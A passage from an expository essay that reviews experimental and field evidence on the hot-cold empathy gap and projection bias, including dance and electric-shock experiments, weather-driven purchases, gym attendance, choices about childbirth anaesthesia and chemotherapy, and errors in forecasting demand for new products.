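In the "Sex Machine" experiment, some students watched either the same frightening clip or one that made people angry before predicting whether they would dance. Of these students, 12% said yes, compared with 33% of those who predicted without a clip and 3% of those facing a real dance. The clips therefore removed about 70% of the overestimate. Anger usually makes people more willing to take risks, but the anger clip also lowered willingness to dance, and its effect did not differ reliably from that of the frightening clip. This helps rule out the idea that the frightening clip worked simply by making students avoid risks.

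Exercise had the opposite effect. At a university gym, 12 of the 24 people who were about to exercise said they would dance for $5, compared with 19 of the 24 who had just finished. Those who had finished also asked for less money on average, $13 instead of $27. Van Boven and colleagues chose exercise because it briefly reduces anxiety and increases confidence, so they expected people who had just exercised to find it harder to imagine being anxious on stage.

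This result is easier to explain in other ways. People who feel more confident after exercise may think they would dance better, without misjudging how stage fright would affect them. Nobody at the gym had to dance, so the experiment can't show that exercise made predictions worse. Measuring people's emotions would also have helped, but Van Boven and colleagues decided against it because asking people about their feelings can weaken the effect of those feelings on their judgments.

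### Whether unpaid answers are merely careless

A sceptic could say that the imagined answers in all these experiments tell us little, because people had no reason to think carefully about them. This objection is stronger than it may appear, because careless answers don't cancel out when the true answer is nearly always no. Someone who ticks yes or no at random has a 50% chance of ticking yes, so random answers would make students seem more willing to dance than they are.

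But for this to turn 8% into 31%, more than half of the students in the hypothetical group would have had to answer at random. Random answers also fail to explain the food experiment. Bids ranged from $0 to $4, so random bids would average $2 and pull the overall average towards $2. The average imagined bid, $1.63, was further from $2 than the average real bid, $1.92.

A sceptic might instead say that people try to look good when their answers don't commit them to anything. Agreeing to dance makes them seem brave, as saying that pigs' feet wouldn't bother them makes them seem tough. This fits the direction of both results. Van Boven and colleagues agree that people's wish to think well of themselves probably contributes to overconfidence in everyday life, along with doubts about their ability that arise only at the last moment.

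The film clips are the best evidence that wanting to seem brave and answering carelessly don't fully explain the gap between imagined and real choices. Students who had watched a frightening or angering film had as much reason to seem brave as the others, and no more reason to answer carefully, but they gave less courageous answers. The first choice about the funny story also had real consequences, because the instructions told students that those who agreed would speak in front of the class. A third still agreed, and most of them later backed out.

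To test whether a bad mood simply makes people less willing to do anything, Van Boven and colleagues asked another 82 students about two tasks, again before or after the horror clip. Willingness to dance was 28% before the clip and 12% after it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Willingness to transcribe two interviews, which is dull but not embarrassing, hardly changed, from 50% to 45%. This suggests that fear reduced willingness to do the embarrassing task in particular, though the groups were too small to settle the question.

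The films may have helped people understand how they would feel on stage, or just made them more cautious about it. Students were overconfident to begin with, so anything that made them less willing would have made their predictions more accurate. A better test would use a performance that people are more willing to give than they expect. Van Boven and colleagues mention a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Steven Sherman in which people were more willing to sing the American national anthem down the phone, as a favour to researchers, than they had predicted. If a frightening film made those predictions worse, that would suggest that it makes people more cautious without helping them understand how they would feel.

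### Money against someone else's pain

Moral choices often involve strong feelings too, but it is harder to predict how those feelings will affect the choice. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each participant £20 and let them spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to protect another person from a painful electric shock. The more they spent, the weaker the shock, and £1 prevented it. At the end, they could press a button that multiplied their remaining money by a random number up to ten, for a maximum of £200.

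Participants met the other person, who was working with the researchers, and felt a mild shock themselves. They then watched a recording of real shocks, which they believed was live video of the other person's hand. In this version, 20 participants kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep anything.

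The researchers also described the experiment to 88 other people, and 74% of them expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real. Most of them therefore got the direction of the change wrong. The projection-bias model doesn't allow for this error, though these people were predicting others' behaviour rather than their own.

FeldmanHall and colleagues say their explanation is consistent with the hot-cold empathy gap. On their account, people follow the rule against hurting others when they imagine the choice, but real money tempts them more than they expect. As in the food experiment, two feelings compete and people underestimate one more than the other. But in the food experiment money mattered less than people's imagined bids implied, and here it seems to matter more. The empathy gap can plausibly explain both results if disgust is stronger than the pain of losing a few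 dollars and the hope of £200 is stronger than sympathy for a stranger, but it could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

Their second study raises a more serious problem for this explanation. They tested three more imagined versions, each more detailed than the last:

- a longer written description
- a computer version in which people made all 20 decisions
- a version in which people also met the other person and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary

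People kept more money in each version than in the one before. In the most realistic version, they kept about as much as people in the real experiment, even though no real money was at stake. The temptation of real money therefore can't explain most of the original difference.

The way the question was asked may explain some of the difference between imagined and real choices. People who read the short description were asked whether they would spend the £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep it. The reported average and spread match two of the 26 people saying they would keep all £20 and the other 24 saying they would keep nothing. In the real experiment, people could compromise in every round by paying 50p for a weaker shock. Someone who would refuse to keep £20 in exchange for a stranger getting all the shocks might still choose that compromise in each of the 20 rounds.

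The sample shock may also have reassured people. Participants in the real experiment rated its pain only 3.25 out of 10, so it may have seemed milder than the "painful" shocks they would have imagined from a description. In the ice-water experiment, feeling the pain first made people less willing to accept more of it. But here, people who had met the other person and felt a shock kept more money than those who had done neither. A better understanding of pain does not easily explain that difference.

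Participants could also have kept money because they doubted the shocks were real. The researchers excluded four who expressed serious doubts. The 15 who believed most firmly still kept £11.75, so disbelief probably explains little. The difference between what people said they would do and what they did is large and seems real, but much of it may come from details that the short description left out.

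### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, based an experiment on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the laboratory, students saw a cage with five mice and another with one. They had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would send a very painful shock to the single mouse instead of the five. No mouse received a shock, but the students did not know this.

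Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% let the shock go to the five mice. Of another 83 who only read about the situation, 34% said they would. Real consequences therefore made people more willing to harm one animal to spare several.

The empathy gap doesn't predict this result, because it is unclear which feeling people underestimated. Someone might press the button out of pity for the five frightened mice, or refuse because they are reluctant to hurt a mouse themselves. Many psychologists link that reluctance to emotion, and weighing up the numbers to deliberate reasoning. On their theory, the stronger emotions of a real choice should have made more people refuse to press, but fewer refused. Students with more empathy for animals felt more uncomfortable about the choice but did not choose differently.

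The two groups also answered a set of ten moral dilemmas at different times. Students in the hypothetical group answered them just before reading about the mice, while the others had answered them a week or two earlier. Having just thought about sacrificing people may have made some students more reluctant to sacrifice a mouse. When the researchers asked students afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, the average answer was 55%. Many may have felt uneasy without quite believing that their choice would hurt anything, although excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results.

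Bostyn and colleagues also reported that students' answers to the ten dilemmas predicted what they would do in the imagined mouse experiment but not in the real one. Critics pointed out that this does not show the two relationships differ, and a direct test found no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point but noted that their study was too small for that test to be informative.

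A newer and larger experiment suggests that imagined choices do have some predictive value. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 438 participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and giving it to a third person instead. This time the shocks were real. Participants' answers to traditional dilemmas predicted what they did, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, describes the connection as very modest. It helps predict which individuals will shock the third person, but it doesn't show whether people in general are more willing to do so than they imagine.

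The same experiment varied how close people had to be to the person they harmed. Some had to walk up and press a button on the person's shoulder, while others could act from a distance. Closeness did not affect what people did, though it might have made them more reluctant if it stirs up feelings that people fail to foresee.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. Many reversed their decision, and their first choices did not predict their second. Some explained that they wanted to share the pain fairly, now that one side had already suffered. Others reasoned that the two people sitting together at least had each other for company while the third was alone, a consideration that the usual dilemmas leave out.

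## Evidence from purchases, gyms and hospitals

Shops, gyms and hospitals keep records of decisions that people would have made without any experiment, and some of these involve thousands of dollars or a dangerous treatment. But nobody assigns shoppers or patients to a hot or a cold state. Researchers have to find something that changes how people feel when they decide but barely changes what they will need later. The weather often does this. (Confusingly, a shivering shopper is in a hot state, because they feel the discomfort at that moment.)

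### Coats ordered on cold days

In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang analysed catalogue orders for cold-weather items. The colder it was on the day of the order, the more likely buyers were to return the item. A drop of 30°F (about 17°C) raised the probability of a return by 3.95%. If buyers normally return 100 of every 1,000 items, they would return about 104 after such a drop.

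Sales figures alone would have been much weaker evidence, because people may order more coats on cold days for good reasons, such as being reminded that their old coat is worn out. Those buyers should be at least as likely as others to keep the new coat. Buyers who overestimated how much they would want it are more likely to regret the order once the weather changes.

Suppose a coat costs $100 and returning it takes $10 worth of trouble. On an ordinary day, shoppers value the coat correctly, so they buy it only if it is worth at least $100 to them. On a very cold day, they all overvalue it by $20, so they buy it if it is really worth at least $80 to them. When the weather returns to normal, buyers send the coat back if it is worth less than $90 to them. Those to whom it is worth between $90 and $100 keep it, although they would not have bought it on an ordinary day.

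Counting returns therefore misses many mistaken purchases, so the small increase Conlin and colleagues found doesn't mean the bias is small. The number of returns also depends on how much trouble it is to send an item back and how many shoppers were close to buying anyway. To estimate the size of the bias, they had to fit a model of how people decide what to order and what to keep.

A return doesn't show whether the mistake was ordering the item or sending it back. Someone who unpacks a heavy coat on a mild afternoon may undervalue it and return something they would have been glad of in January. Both errors come from giving too much weight to the current weather, so the difference hardly matters for testing projection bias in general, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether shoppers need protection from their impulses.

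The other main worry is that cold days may attract different customers. People who rarely order from catalogues might do so when it is too cold to go out, and might choose the wrong size more often. Comparing orders by the same household in different weather would help rule this out.

### Convertibles, swimming pools and air conditioners

Cars are a harder test because they cost far more than coats, so people have more reason to think carefully. In *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, Busse and colleagues (2012) analyzed more than forty million vehicle transactions and found that purchases of convertibles, four-wheel-drive vehicles and black cars depended heavily on the weather at the time. But a car lasts for years, and buyers can learn almost nothing from one warm week about how much warm weather they will have over that time.

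The same research covered four million house sales and found that a swimming pool or central air conditioning added more to the price of houses sold in summer. Only a small difference would be reasonable, since a family that buys in June instead of December and stays for ten years gains at most one extra summer of use.

Because these are sales records, other explanations are possible. Sunshine makes a test drive with the roof down more informative as well as more pleasant. Warm weather might also lead people to buy a month earlier than they otherwise would have, in which case sales should dip afterwards. In the version published in 2015, Busse and colleagues also considered salience, meaning that the weather draws attention to one feature of a car. A buyer affected by salience may accurately predict how much they will enjoy an open roof but forget to consider the luggage space.

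Quick resales could help here, as returns did for coats. If convertibles bought in unusually warm weather were resold sooner than other convertibles, that would suggest their owners regretted buying them. But resales would reveal only the worst mistakes, because a used car sells for much less than a new one and most disappointed owners will keep theirs. Resales also wouldn't distinguish projection bias from salience, since a buyer who forgot about the luggage might regret the purchase too.

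More recent evidence on appliances suggests that attention does play a part. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* (2023) reports that shops sell more air conditioners on hot days and fewer clothes dryers on hot, windy days, when laundry dries outside for free. The weather had no effect on sales of appliances whose usefulness doesn't depend on it, so the rise in air conditioner sales wasn't just due to people shopping more on hot days.

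On hot days, people also searched less before buying an air conditioner, and the extra purchases were less efficient models. Projection bias alone doesn't easily explain this, because someone who expects every summer day to feel like today should expect to run the machine constantly, which makes an efficient model more attractive. The pattern fits a buyer who wants quick relief and pays little attention to next year's electricity bill. The researchers explain it with models of memory and attention. Present bias could also contribute, because the relief and the lower price come before the higher bills. Buying an air conditioner during a heatwave is still a much weaker sign of error than ordering a coat and sending it back, since the buyer gets most of the benefit when they need it most.

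### Paying people to go to the gym

None of these records include a forecast, so researchers use what shoppers bought to infer what they expected. At gyms, researchers can instead ask people how often they will go and then count their visits.

For *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they did not regularly use a gym. Everyone could earn $25 for going once in the first week. A randomly chosen half could then earn $100 by going twice a week for the next four weeks, and about 80% of them earned it. The analysis covers 54 people in the $100 group and 57 in the comparison group. The gym's card reader recorded visits for 37 weeks before the experiment and for more than half a year after the paid month.

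Just before and just after the paid month, all participants predicted their gym visits in five later weeks. Most of the questions asked them to assume they would earn between $1 and $7 for each day they went. Acland and Levy then unexpectedly gave participants one of these offers for real, to compare predicted and actual visits under the same payment.

People greatly overestimated how often they would go. Before the paid month, the average prediction for a week without payment was about 1.6 visits, although no participant had averaged as many as two a week beforehand and nearly half had never gone. People also expected small payments to motivate them much more than they did:

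| Payment per day attended | Extra visits predicted per week | Extra visits made per week |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| $2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| $3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| $5 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| $7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The estimates for each payment are rough because few people received each offer, but the predictions were too high at every level.

Acland and Levy attribute most of this to naive present bias. The effort of going to the gym is immediate and the health benefit comes later, and people fail to foresee how much that will matter on the day. The way people valued the offers supports this. Someone who expects to earn $6 by going three times at $2 a visit should value the offer at more than $6 if they fear they would otherwise stay at home, because the offer will push them to go. On average, people valued the offers at slightly less than what they expected to earn, so they don't seem to have wanted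 the push.

An empathy gap could produce the same predictions. Someone in a meeting room in the early afternoon may not appreciate how unwilling they will feel to go to the gym after a day of classes. To separate the two biases, Acland and Levy would have had to ask some people when they were tired and others when they were rested, as Augenblick and Rabin did with transcription. People may also have misjudged how much free time they would have. Between the two meetings, they lowered their predictions by about 0.7 visits a week, even when Acland and Levy compared predictions made equally far ahead. They may have realised how busy the semester would be, or they may have started it enthusiastic and assumed they would stay that way.

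### A habit that may not have existed

The paid month was meant to test projection bias more directly. If going regularly makes people like the gym more, someone with projection bias will underestimate that change beforehand. In the eight weeks after the payments stopped, the group that had been paid went 0.19 more times a week than the comparison group, an increase that roughly doubled average attendance. The difference largely disappeared after the winter break.

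Acland and Levy tested whether people had foreseen this by comparing how the two groups revised their predictions. Both groups lowered them, but for weeks without payment the paid group lowered them by 0.42 visits less. Acland and Levy inferred that people in the paid group had not foreseen their new habit and took it into account only once they had it. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculated that the habit made a visit worth $2.60 more and that people had predicted only 16 cents of this increase. This gives an α of 0.94 in the projection-bias model, far above the roughly 0.3 for snacks.

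März (2019), in *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"*, reported that the habit result depended on misreported statistical estimates. The correct estimates did not confirm that people had formed a habit. On this view, participants were right not to predict one, so the α of 0.94 does not measure a prediction error.

März goes a little too far in concluding that there was no habit, because the experiment was too small to exclude a modest one. But a test of whether people foresee a change needs good evidence that the change happened, and this experiment doesn't provide it. Even by the original figures, the effect of 0.19 visits had a standard error of 0.095, so the data fit anything from almost no effect to one nearly twice as large.

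If there really was no habit, the puzzle is instead why the people who had just spent a month at the gym became more optimistic relative to the others, when their attendance gave them little reason to. They may have assumed that the momentum of the paid month would last. That would be the opposite of the error Acland and Levy proposed, and closer to that of the hungry shopper who expects to stay hungry. The evidence for it is weak, as the standard error of the 0.42 estimate is half the size of the estimate.

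Larger experiments make a lasting gym habit look less likely. *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?* describes one with 836 new members of a private gym. Some could earn a reward worth $30 or $60 by going at least nine times in their first six weeks. The rewards had only a moderate effect during those weeks and none on later visits. The comparison is imperfect because the rewards were smaller and new members had already decided to start exercising. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, found that workers at a large company responded strongly to payments for using the company gym, but the long-run effects were modest at best.

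The evidence that people overestimate how often they will go to the gym has held up better than the evidence that going forms a habit. The new members also went much less often than they had expected. People therefore do mispredict how much they will exercise, but gym records provide little evidence of whether they underestimate how exercise will change their tastes.

Social media use may be a better place to look for that error. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) temporarily paid people to use social media less, and the reduction persisted after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. Their other evidence suggests that people pay little attention to the habit when deciding how much to use social media, and that they are only partly aware of their self-control problems, which Allcott and colleagues estimate cause 31% of social media use. The projection-bias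 model covers both people who ignore a habit, with α equal to 1, and people who forecast it but get its size wrong, with α below 1.

### Anaesthesia in childbirth

A woman plans for childbirth while she is free of pain, and hospital staff then see what she wants when the pain comes. In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) compared women's preferences before, during and about a month after labour. Beforehand, the women generally wanted to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour they cared more about avoiding pain, and afterwards they again preferred to avoid anaesthesia.

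The third measurement makes this study more useful than one that showed only a change of mind. If the women had only learned that labour was worse than they thought, they should still have wanted anaesthesia a month later. Their return to the original preference suggests that what they wanted depended on whether they were in pain. They might also have forgotten what they had learned, but that explanation is close to the empathy gap itself. It resembles what happened to distracted people in the ice-water experiment, who agreed to more pain a week later.

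Present bias fits the pattern just as well. Before labour, both the pain and the disadvantages of anaesthesia lie in the future. During labour the pain is immediate and so gets extra weight, which it loses again by a month later. Christensen-Szalanski explained the reversals by the way people discount the future. Loewenstein objected in 1996 that some women should then have changed their minds as labour approached, not only once it had begun. That is a good objection to theories in which discounting changes gradually as an event comes closer, but not to the β model, in which only the present moment gets extra weight and the reversal should therefore come exactly when the pain does.

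This evidence also lacks a forecast. Many women who prefer to avoid anaesthesia may know that they will ask for it. If researchers asked in late pregnancy both "What do you want?" and "What do you expect to ask for during labour?", they could compare the second answer with what each woman later requested and see how many had mispredicted.

Not all women change their minds once labour begins. *Exploring Labor Analgesia as an Alternative to Caesarean Section* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the share of women willing to have an epidural, an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body, rose from 27.9% before contractions began to 48.2% afterwards, but about half were still unwilling. Some may have had an easier labour, and others may have had objections that the pain did not weaken.

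### Chemotherapy for a small chance

Serious illness produces even larger differences. Researchers at a London teaching hospital described an intensive course of chemotherapy with severe side effects to 100 people who had just learned that they had cancer. They asked how much benefit would make the treatment worthwhile, and put the same question to 100 similar people without cancer and to several groups of doctors and nurses. The median answers were:

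| Benefit of treatment | Cancer patients | Similar people without cancer | Doctors and nurses, by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cure | 1% | 50% | 10–50% |
| Longer life | 12 months | 24–60 months | 12–24 months |
| Chance of relief from symptoms | 10% | 75% | 50–75% |

About 53% of the cancer patients would have accepted intensive treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, the smallest chance on the questionnaire, compared with 19% of the people without cancer.

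The difference between the patients and the healthy people fits the empathy gap, since people who feel well may not appreciate how much a slim chance of survival would matter to them if they had cancer. But the two groups were made up of different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone mispredicted their own choice. The patients had also already agreed to be referred to a cancer unit, and people who would refuse chemotherapy whatever the odds are less likely to get that far.

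The answers from the doctors and nurses suggest that the gap was not mainly due to patients knowing more about the illness or its treatment. Doctors and nurses knew more about chemotherapy than anyone and still wanted far better odds than the patients did. Half of the patients answered again three months after starting treatment, and their answers had not changed significantly. Experience of chemotherapy did not put them off. It also does not seem that they had accepted it only in the panic of the first few days, although they still had cancer and may still have been afraid.

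Healthy people also tend to think that life with an illness is worse than patients say it is, as the dialysis studies found. This could explain why they wanted more extra months to accept the side effects, since they expected to enjoy those months less. It can't explain their answers about a cure, because someone who thinks life with cancer would be dreadful should be more willing to gamble on escaping it.

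Patients' own reports may not be a perfect standard. In *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, Ubel and colleagues concluded that patients misreport their well-being, but that healthy people also mispredict how illness would affect them emotionally.

Cancer may also change what people value. A parent of young children may learn at diagnosis that an extra year matters more than comfort, and still think so if the cancer goes away. Their values have changed, which doesn't mean that fear has carried them away or that they were careless before. To tell this apart from an empathy gap, researchers would need to follow the same people from health into illness and, where possible, through recovery. If preferences return to their old level after recovery, they probably depended on being ill, while a change that persists looks more like a lasting shift in values or something learned.

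Loewenstein argued in 2005 that healthy people take too many risks with their health because they don't appreciate what illness would be like. He also argued, according to the summary in Wikipedia's article *Hot-cold empathy gap*, that fear after a diagnosis can push patients towards more aggressive treatment than they will later be glad of. The London answers are consistent with both errors and don't show which group was closer to the truth.

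He also argued that clinicians undertreat pain because they are not in pain themselves. Their misjudgment of a patient's pain can add to the patient's own error in predicting it. If a woman wrote in her birth plan that she wanted no epidural but asks for one during labor, a midwife who feels fine may find the plan more convincing than the request.

### Whose preference should count

If a woman in labor wants something different from what she chose in her birth plan while calm, somebody has to decide which preference to follow. Better data on how well people predict their preferences would not fully answer that question.

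Living wills and other advance directives give priority to the earlier self, because they record which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to speak. They rely on healthy people being able to predict what they would want when ill, and Loewenstein's argument gives reason to doubt that they can. The London results suggest that a healthy person might use a directive to refuse a treatment that they would later accept for a very small chance of benefit.

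American law requires hospitals to offer patients advance directive forms on admission, when many of them are ill and frightened. These patients may make the hot-to-cold error and ask for every treatment, or for none, because of how they feel that day. People receiving end-of-life care seem to do something similar when they report their will to live. Their answers reflect how they feel at the time more than how they feel on average over a longer period.

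The case for following a person's later choice is strongest when the earlier one relied on a false forecast. A woman who refused an epidural because she expected to cope knows more about the pain by the time she asks for one. Likewise, Kaufmann's student who gives up her application would be worse off if she were held to her morning plan.

The case for following the later choice is weaker when the person predicted the reversal. Suppose a woman tells her midwife in advance that she will probably beg for an epidural and explains why she still doesn't want one. She has already taken the pain into account, so being in pain adds little new information. Even so, few people would think the midwife entitled to refuse her. Her correct prediction gives her earlier wish more authority, but she is still the one who has to bear the pain, and she can speak for herself.

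Read and van Leeuwen's rule is that the preference people hold when the consequences occur should decide. It gives only partial guidance here, because the woman feels the pain during labour but any lasting effects of the anaesthetic come afterwards. Counting her answers does not settle the question either. Women in the 1984 study preferred to avoid anaesthesia on two of the three occasions they were asked, but they were free of pain on both, so the second answer may only repeat the error in the first.

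Kaufmann's analysis of work implies that neither plans nor impulses are always the better guide. He considers someone with projection bias who must produce a fixed amount by a deadline and whose productivity changes from day to day. Working today leaves less to do later, but how valuable that seems depends on how tired the person is. If productivity steadily rises or steadily falls, the person always does less on a given day than they planned the evening before. This change of plan brings them closer to the best schedule when productivity is falling and takes them further from it when productivity is rising.

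Sometimes people can no longer carry out or even understand a plan they made earlier. Big Think's *Why Today's Healthy You Has Trouble Planning for Tomorrow's Sick You* describes a doctor with Alzheimer's disease who collected a lethal supply of pills so that he could avoid the worst of the illness. By the time it came, he no longer remembered what the pills were for. He may have been right about what he would have wanted with his memory intact. An empathy gap is a reason to distrust a forecast, but his case raises the question of whether his earlier wishes still bound him after he had forgotten the reasons for them. An advance directive would have let others act for him, but they would have had to answer that question.

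### What the records leave out

Laboratory studies leave some doubt about whether people still make these errors when they spend their own money on things they chose themselves. The catalogue returns are the best field evidence that they do, because the same buyers first paid for an item and then sent it back. Businesses may notice only a small part of the error, though, if most people keep what they should not have bought.

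A clean test would need to record how a person felt when deciding, what they expected to want, how they felt when the consequences came and what they wanted then. No single source has all four. Catalogue records include both the first choice and the later one but no forecasts, and researchers use the outdoor temperature as a proxy for how people felt. Gym data include forecasts and visits but no measure of tiredness or enthusiasm at either time. Hospital studies cover the strongest feelings, but illness and labour bring new information, new advice and sometimes new values along with the pain and fear. The snack experiments could hold information, advice and values constant because so little was at stake.

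## Forecasting demand for products that do not yet exist

Catalogue sellers can learn from returned coats, and gyms can compare members' forecasts with their visits. A firm deciding whether to develop a new product has no such records, so it usually asks people whether they would buy it and how much they would pay. If the product relieves or causes a strong feeling, respondents have to predict what they would want from it while having that feeling, even though they don't have the feeling now and have never used the product.

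Alexander (2008), in *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, describes GO Corporation, which promoted a pen-operated computer in the late 1980s. The company raised $75 million from investors and faced determined competitors, yet after six years it had "a great product that doesn't sell" and soon went out of business. Alexander blames the firm for overlooking how hard it is for people to judge how useful such a machine would be to them.

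### What respondents and forecasters lack

Alexander uses the marketing researcher Steve Hoeffler's definition of "really new" products. Such a product lets people do things they can't easily do now, but they have to change their habits to benefit from it. They are also unsure how much they would benefit and how much they should give up for it. People have few of these doubts about a slightly better television.

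Suppose a firm plans to sell a device that relieves back pain at night. Someone who answers its questionnaire over lunch may know that their back hurts at night, and may even rate the pain correctly, but still give it too little weight when naming a price. If the device works only when the user sleeps in a tight harness, the respondent also has to imagine the discomfort of wearing one through the night without ever having felt it.

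When a product is new, the firm has no past sales to check people's answers against. If half the people who said last year that they would buy an existing product did so, the firm can halve this year's figure. For a new product, it has to take the correction from other launches, which works only if people mispredict whether they will buy the new product about as badly as they did for the old ones. The firm also can't ask people to pay real money, because researchers can only ask hypothetical questions about the price of something that doesn't exist, as Schmidt, Steiner and colleagues point out in *Hitting the bullseye*.

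### How well stated intentions predict purchases

Firms rely heavily on questions about purchase intentions. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, cites a 1989 study in which 70–90% of market research firms' clients said they regularly measured and used purchase intentions. A typical question asks how likely someone is to buy a product within a certain number of months and offers five answers, from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy".

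Stated purchase intentions are related to later sales, but events can stop people from buying what they intended to buy. Morwitz gives the example of people who plan to replace a car within six months but then lose their jobs, face a large home repair bill or find that the new model is delayed. None of these people mispredicted how they would feel about the car. An unfulfilled intention is therefore much weaker evidence of an empathy gap than a smoker's revised price for delaying a cigarette by five minutes.

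Purchase intentions are worth collecting for existing products. Armstrong, Kumar and Morwitz (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, found that combined forecasts based on intentions had errors about one-third smaller than forecasts that extended past sales. Forecasters cannot make this comparison for a new product because it has no past sales.

In the 2007 published version of *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (1997), Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta reported that intentions were more strongly correlated with purchases for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for non-durable ones, and over short periods than over long ones. Asking about a particular brand or model also worked better than asking about a whole category. A firm still deciding what to build is therefore poorly placed to rely on stated intentions, since its product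 is new, the launch may be years away, and there may be no definite model to ask about.

A low correlation between stated intentions and purchases is a more serious problem than general overstatement. If the number of people who said they would buy a product were always twice the number who did, a forecaster could halve it to get an accurate forecast. No single correction works when the ratio varies from product to product.

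Alexander's surveys show how the share of intended purchases that people actually make can vary with a product's newness. In 2004, 2,692 people answered questions about 28 communication and entertainment products, of which Alexander classed 12 as really new and 10 as only slightly new. Among people who didn't own a given product, the intention to get it within six months was more than four times as common for the least new products, such as plasma televisions, as for the newest, such as blogging services. About four months later, 620 of those who had intended to buy something reported what they had bought. Alexander estimated that 28–37% had followed through on the least new product and 13–19% on the newest. The difference grew in the months after people stated their intention.

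That result is less secure than it looks. When Alexander reanalysed the data with each product as a single observation, newness alone no longer had a statistically significant effect on follow-through. The effect was significant once he controlled for price and for how many people already owned the product. The follow-up also took place before the six months ended, so some people still had time to buy.

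The products in these surveys mostly provided entertainment or communication, not relief from pain or fear, so the results are weak evidence about empathy gaps. In another study, Alexander found that people who intended to buy really new products were less likely to have planned when and where to get them, and came across less new information about them. Their intentions may simply have faded. A forecaster should expect such errors for any unfamiliar product, before considering whether it will make anyone feel better or worse.

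Surveys of people who intend to buy also show how many said yes and then didn't buy, but they miss everyone who said no and later bought the product. Morwitz notes that a person who says no is less likely to act against that answer than a person who says yes. Still, people who say no can be so numerous that they account for most of the sales. If 100 out of 1,000 people say yes and 30 of them buy, while 5% of the 900 who say no buy, then 45 of the 75 buyers had said no. For a product that relieves a feeling people underestimate, the missed customers would be among those who said no.

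To measure both kinds of error, researchers have to question people before a launch and then record who buys. Infosino (1986), in *Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings*, surveyed people by post a few weeks before a product was introduced and then related their ratings to purchases. The firm's promotion and distribution also significantly affected sales, so the relation between what people say and what they buy does not depend on their psychology alone.

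### How much people overstate what they would pay

Researchers have measured hypothetical bias, the gap between stated and real payments, often enough for several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Their estimates differ widely:

- John List and Craig Gallet, in a 2001 meta-analysis, found that people overstated the value of goods by a factor of about three on average.
- A later set of 462 comparisons from 87 valuation studies puts the overstatement at a factor of about two.
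- Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average overstatement of about 21%.

Schmidt and Bijmolt studied consumer goods, while the other two analyses also covered public goods such as environmental protection, so the difference doesn't mean that people became more honest over twenty years. List and Gallet found a smaller bias for private goods than for public ones. People have little practice putting a price on a clean river, and they may name a large sum to show support for it.

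A few extreme results can also strongly affect an average of ratios. If four studies find that people overstate by factors of 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 10, the mean is about 3.5, although three of the four found an overstatement of 40% or less. Extreme values are common in this literature, and researchers disagree about whether to remove them. Atozou (2020) describes the meta-analyses' results as mixed.

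For a consumer product, the most relevant of these figures is 21%, which comes from Schmidt and Bijmolt's meta-analysis of 115 estimates in 77 studies. They also found more bias for expensive products and for specialty goods, which include many really new products. Many firms prefer indirect methods, in which people choose between versions of a product with different features and prices, and analysts work out the value of each feature from the choices. *Quick but not dirty*, Marketing Center's summary of the same meta-analysis, reports that these methods overestimated real willingness to pay by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, even though indirect methods should make it harder for respondents to guess what the firm wants to hear.

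Applying any of these figures mechanically to a product that changes how people feel could mislead. To measure hypothetical bias, researchers need something they can sell, and they usually ask for the imagined and the real price in similar settings. Someone who pays real money for a back-pain device at midday may be as free of pain as someone who only imagines paying. The comparison then shows how real money affects the answer, but not how much more the device would be worth to someone in pain at three in the morning.

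### Two products and the direction of the error

A worked example shows why one correction can't fit every product. The numbers are invented.

Product A only relieves a discomfort. People who feel the discomfort would pay $40 to be rid of it, but calm respondents imagine that relief is worth only $20. Product B gives a benefit worth $60, and people predict this correctly, but it is unpleasant to use. The unpleasantness lowers the product's value to the user by $40, while calm respondents imagine a reduction of only $20. Money also matters less to respondents in a survey, because they don't have to part with it. Suppose that paying an imaginary dollar hurts 80% as much as paying a real one.

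Respondents think A is worth $20, so they name the price at which the imagined pain of paying equals $20, which is $20 ÷ 0.8 = $25. They think B is worth $60 − $20 = $40, so they name $40 ÷ 0.8 = $50. Once people know how both products feel and have to pay real money, A is worth $40 to them and B is worth $60 − $40 = $20.

| | Stated value | Stated value after removing the money error | Real value |
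|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, which removes a discomfort | $25 | $20 | $40 |
| Product B, which is unpleasant to use | $50 | $40 | $20 |

In the survey results, B is worth twice as much as A, but the reverse is true in use. If both cost $30, the firm would wrongly develop B and drop A. Correcting for the usual overstatement wouldn't help, because lowering both figures by the same proportion keeps B ahead and moves the estimate for A further from the truth.

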